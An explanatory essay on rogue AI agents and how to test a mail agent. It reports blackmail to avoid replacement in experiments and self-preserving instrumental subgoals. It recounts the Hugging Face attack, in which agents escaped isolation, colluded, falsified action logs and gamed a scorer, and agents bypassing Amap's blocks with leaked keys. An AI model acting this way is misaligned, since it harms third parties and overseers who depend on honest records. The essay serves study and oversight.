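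The best reply is that such experiments look for conditions under which a model will do harm, and don't estimate how often those conditions arise. Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If the model had merely been acting out a far-fetched story, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it took to be tests. But the researchers didn't assign these conclusions at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways too.

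The manager therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often her program would blackmail anyone. They do show that an agent with a respectable goal may still pursue it by unacceptable means. When Anthropic published the post, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. A year later, companies were reporting real cases of agents overstepping their limits.

### Why many goals could favour staying on

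Blackmail to avoid replacement looks like the work of an instrumental subgoal, that of staying in operation. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted this. A machine built only to play chess can't play when it is switched off, and it could win more games with more computing power. (Omohundro's "drives" are such subgoals, not pressures around a set point.)

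Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measure the power of a situation by the average reward an agent could obtain from it, across many possible reward functions, if it always made the best choice.

Suppose a cleaning robot can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and settle in any of three rooms. If each of the four final states gets a random reward from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore the right choice in three cases out of four, and with 99 rooms it would be right in 99 out of 100. The argument also works without random rewards, because swapping the value of "off" with that of each room in turn converts any reward function that makes "off" the best state into three that favour staying on.

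The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The world must have a finite number of states, and the agent must observe them fully and choose perfectly. The environment must also have the right symmetry, so that the outcomes available after switching off match some of those available after staying on. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), extended the result to many agents that choose imperfectly. But "most reward functions" still means most of the mathematically possible ones, and developers don't choose goals at random.

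In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that agents' desires are selected at random. He concluded that such agents, if rational, would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or keep more options open. He found no comparable bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such, so his conclusion was weaker than Omohundro's. In his view, these results give at best weak support to the prediction that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe.

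If the robot in the example could instead switch itself off in any of three places, switching off and staying on would each lead to three final states, and a random reward would favour neither. Staying on had an advantage in the original example only because it left more options open.

Gallow's criticism seems right against the claim that almost any goal makes an agent try to keep running. It is less reassuring about agents with long, open-ended jobs, because continuing to run usually does keep more options open for them. Running next month doesn't help a program answer today's enquiries, but it would help a good deal if the program had to keep every enquiry answered indefinitely. The manager can weaken the incentive by giving the program tasks that end and by accepting a report of failure as a way to end them.

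To test for a subgoal of gaining access, the owner could offer the program extra access in a dozen unrelated jobs, only half of which require it. If the program takes the access only when a job requires it, it is working as intended. If it takes the access every time, it has either the subgoal or a habit of taking access unnecessarily, and the owner has reason to restrict it either way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

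In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

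OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

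Many of the agents had impossible tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that also checked how they had obtained the flags, so they started looking for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

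The investigators' finding modifies earlier accounts. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted OpenAI as saying they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In August, OpenAI still listed looking up solutions as a primary driver, but added that many agents kept going after they had the correct flag because they were reasoning about the scorer.

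The agents' recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack as outside their task. One paused because it had no authority to damage a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for several hours, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. A few refused, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

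Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the investigators found that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases they found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The technique would work on people too, so an owner shouldn't let an agent control the only log of what it does.

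The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and removed some details from the report. They couldn't run the main model or study how its training had produced the behaviour. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk described its analysis as "very credulous" in the Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. That bias would make the agents' explanations look more reasonable than they were.

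### The way into Chengdu Zoo

In autumn 2026, agents on Tencent's cloud platform had to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use, according to Amap, Alibaba's map service. In other runs, the questions were about parks, museums and hospitals. Amap blocked automated requests, but the agents kept looking for other ways to access the service.

Swarmchasers, a loose group of researchers who track such agents, recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October, according to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. The agents went through other websites and used access keys they had found in published code. Most attempts failed, but TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that stored copies of pages returned some entrance figures and one company's exposed key returned real data about places.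 The researchers couldn't tell who had paid for those requests.

Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models. It said some agents had browsed in ways it hadn't intended, but that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Swarmchasers found no sign that the agents had got past Amap's main safeguards.

The researchers then asked the agents about their motives. They hid text on a web page that invited agents to send messages, and several did. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that one said its job was to check map information, but declined to give further details about its system. According to a Bloomberg column in Mint, when a New York Times reporter questioned the agents, they said they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible.

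These answers fit the agents' behaviour but are weak evidence on their own, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. The invitation also contained false claims about how the messaging service had helped other agents, which could have influenced the answers. The requests are better evidence, because the agents kept asking for the kind of information their tasks called for. Nobody has reported that they used their access for anything else.

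### An agenda of its own, or the task pursued too far

Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the Swarmchasers, defines rogue behaviour roughly as acting outside the bounds of a task. Her example in Mint is an agent that has to check a bank balance but has no login details, so it breaks into the bank. Such an agent has no purpose beyond its assignment, but it lacks the limits that a person would have taken for granted.

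The zoo case fits this description almost completely, and much of the Hugging Face case does too. The agents' plans centred on passing their test, and the tasks they discussed were overwhelmingly ones that no model had solved. In an earlier case that looks similar, thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

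Some of what happened on the message board is harder to explain this way. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI reports that some stopped considering their own task and collected access and passwords that might help the group. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, calls this "rational sacrifice", and David Rein of METR describes the agents as a "complex mini-society". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the episode felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

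Many of the volunteers had little to lose by making the sacrifice. They had little of their budget left or believed that they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, and other agents used that argument to press them. OpenAI also trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of this training. If so, the agents had learned a tendency to help other agents and acted on it when their own task was hopeless.

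That tendency counts as part of the agents' own agenda in Franklin and Graesser's sense, because it operated inside them and nobody had assigned it. The published evidence doesn't show that the agents had a lasting aim they would have pursued without a test to pass. They did most of what they did because they pursued the assigned task too far. A trained habit of cooperation explains much of the rest. Of all their behaviour, their search for broadly useful access most resembles an instrumental subgoal.

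OpenAI could test this more directly by giving the same model solvable tasks, or by making "this task is impossible" an answer that earns full marks, and seeing whether the agents still looked for passwords. If they stopped, they had been seeking access to pass the test. If they continued, they were seeking access even when the task didn't require it, and a better task wouldn't fix that. OpenAI says it is now training models to recognise broken tasks and stop, which should help in the first case but may do little for agents that seek access regardless of the task.

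An owner's immediate precautions are the same whether an agent is carrying its assigned task too far or pursuing a new aim. A Hugging Face employee had just as much damage to repair whichever the agents were doing, and limits enforced outside the agent protect against both. The manager should also give her mail program a way to finish without success, with an instruction such as "if you can't reach the client, tell me and stop."

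### Counting incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves more access, invented results or covered their tracks. The Loss of Control Observatory, part of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, had counted more than 1,600 such reported incidents in 2026 by the time Mala Bhargava cited it in a Mint column.

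The observatory's number is much larger partly because it counts many kinds of reports, including those of AI systems that merely ignored an instruction. Neither count gives a rate, since nobody knows how many runs went well. For example, 1,600 incidents would be one in 10,000 if agents had completed 16 million comparable runs, but one in 1,000 if they had completed 1.6 million.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one or as 700. A rising total may mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that more people are watching. The total also misses some cases, because companies in the United States report them voluntarily. Outsiders found the zoo agents before Tencent said anything about them. METR wants companies to log every incident and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, which would at least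 make the numbers comparable.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Public counts don't give a rate, so the manager might test her own program. Suppose she runs it 300 times on invented mail and it never oversteps its limits. If the runs are independent and each has a probability p of a violation, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1 per cent, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

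The test can't exclude a violation rate of 1 per cent, which would mean ten violations a day if a large company used the program for 1,000 runs a day. In general, n clean runs give an upper limit of about 3/n on the violation rate. To lower the limit to one violation a day, the company would need about 3,000 clean runs, and to lower it to one a month, about 90,000.

The runs also have to be independent, and they often aren't. If the manager wrote 30 situations and ran each one ten times, and the program did nearly the same thing every time, she effectively has 30 observations rather than 300. The upper limit is then almost 10 per cent, or about 95 violations a day for the large company.

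The limit applies only to the conditions tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, which would put its rate below about 1.2 per cent, but it did make them when it continued a history that GPT-4o mini had written. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. If the rate were 5 per cent without that set-up and 0.05 per cent with it, a tester who used only the ChatGPT set-up would have an 86 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs, and would learn nothing about the 5 per cent rate without it.

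The inference is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people. Menon and colleagues saw signs of the same awareness in some of their trading runs. If the mail program recognised nine tests out of ten and always behaved well in those, only about 30 of the 300 clean runs would be evidence of how it behaves at work, and the upper limit would again be almost 10 per cent.

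Recognising a test doesn't always make an agent behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and their beliefs about its scorer drove much of what they did. Real behaviour could therefore be better or worse than behaviour in the test, so a tester can't correct the result by assuming that real behaviour is worse by some fixed amount.

The manager would learn more by replaying last month's real mail to a copy of the program that can't send anything than by repeating the same artificial test. She could mix in a few awkward cases, such as an old message containing a client's password. Once the program is live, she could also check a random sample of its actions each week against the mail server's records.
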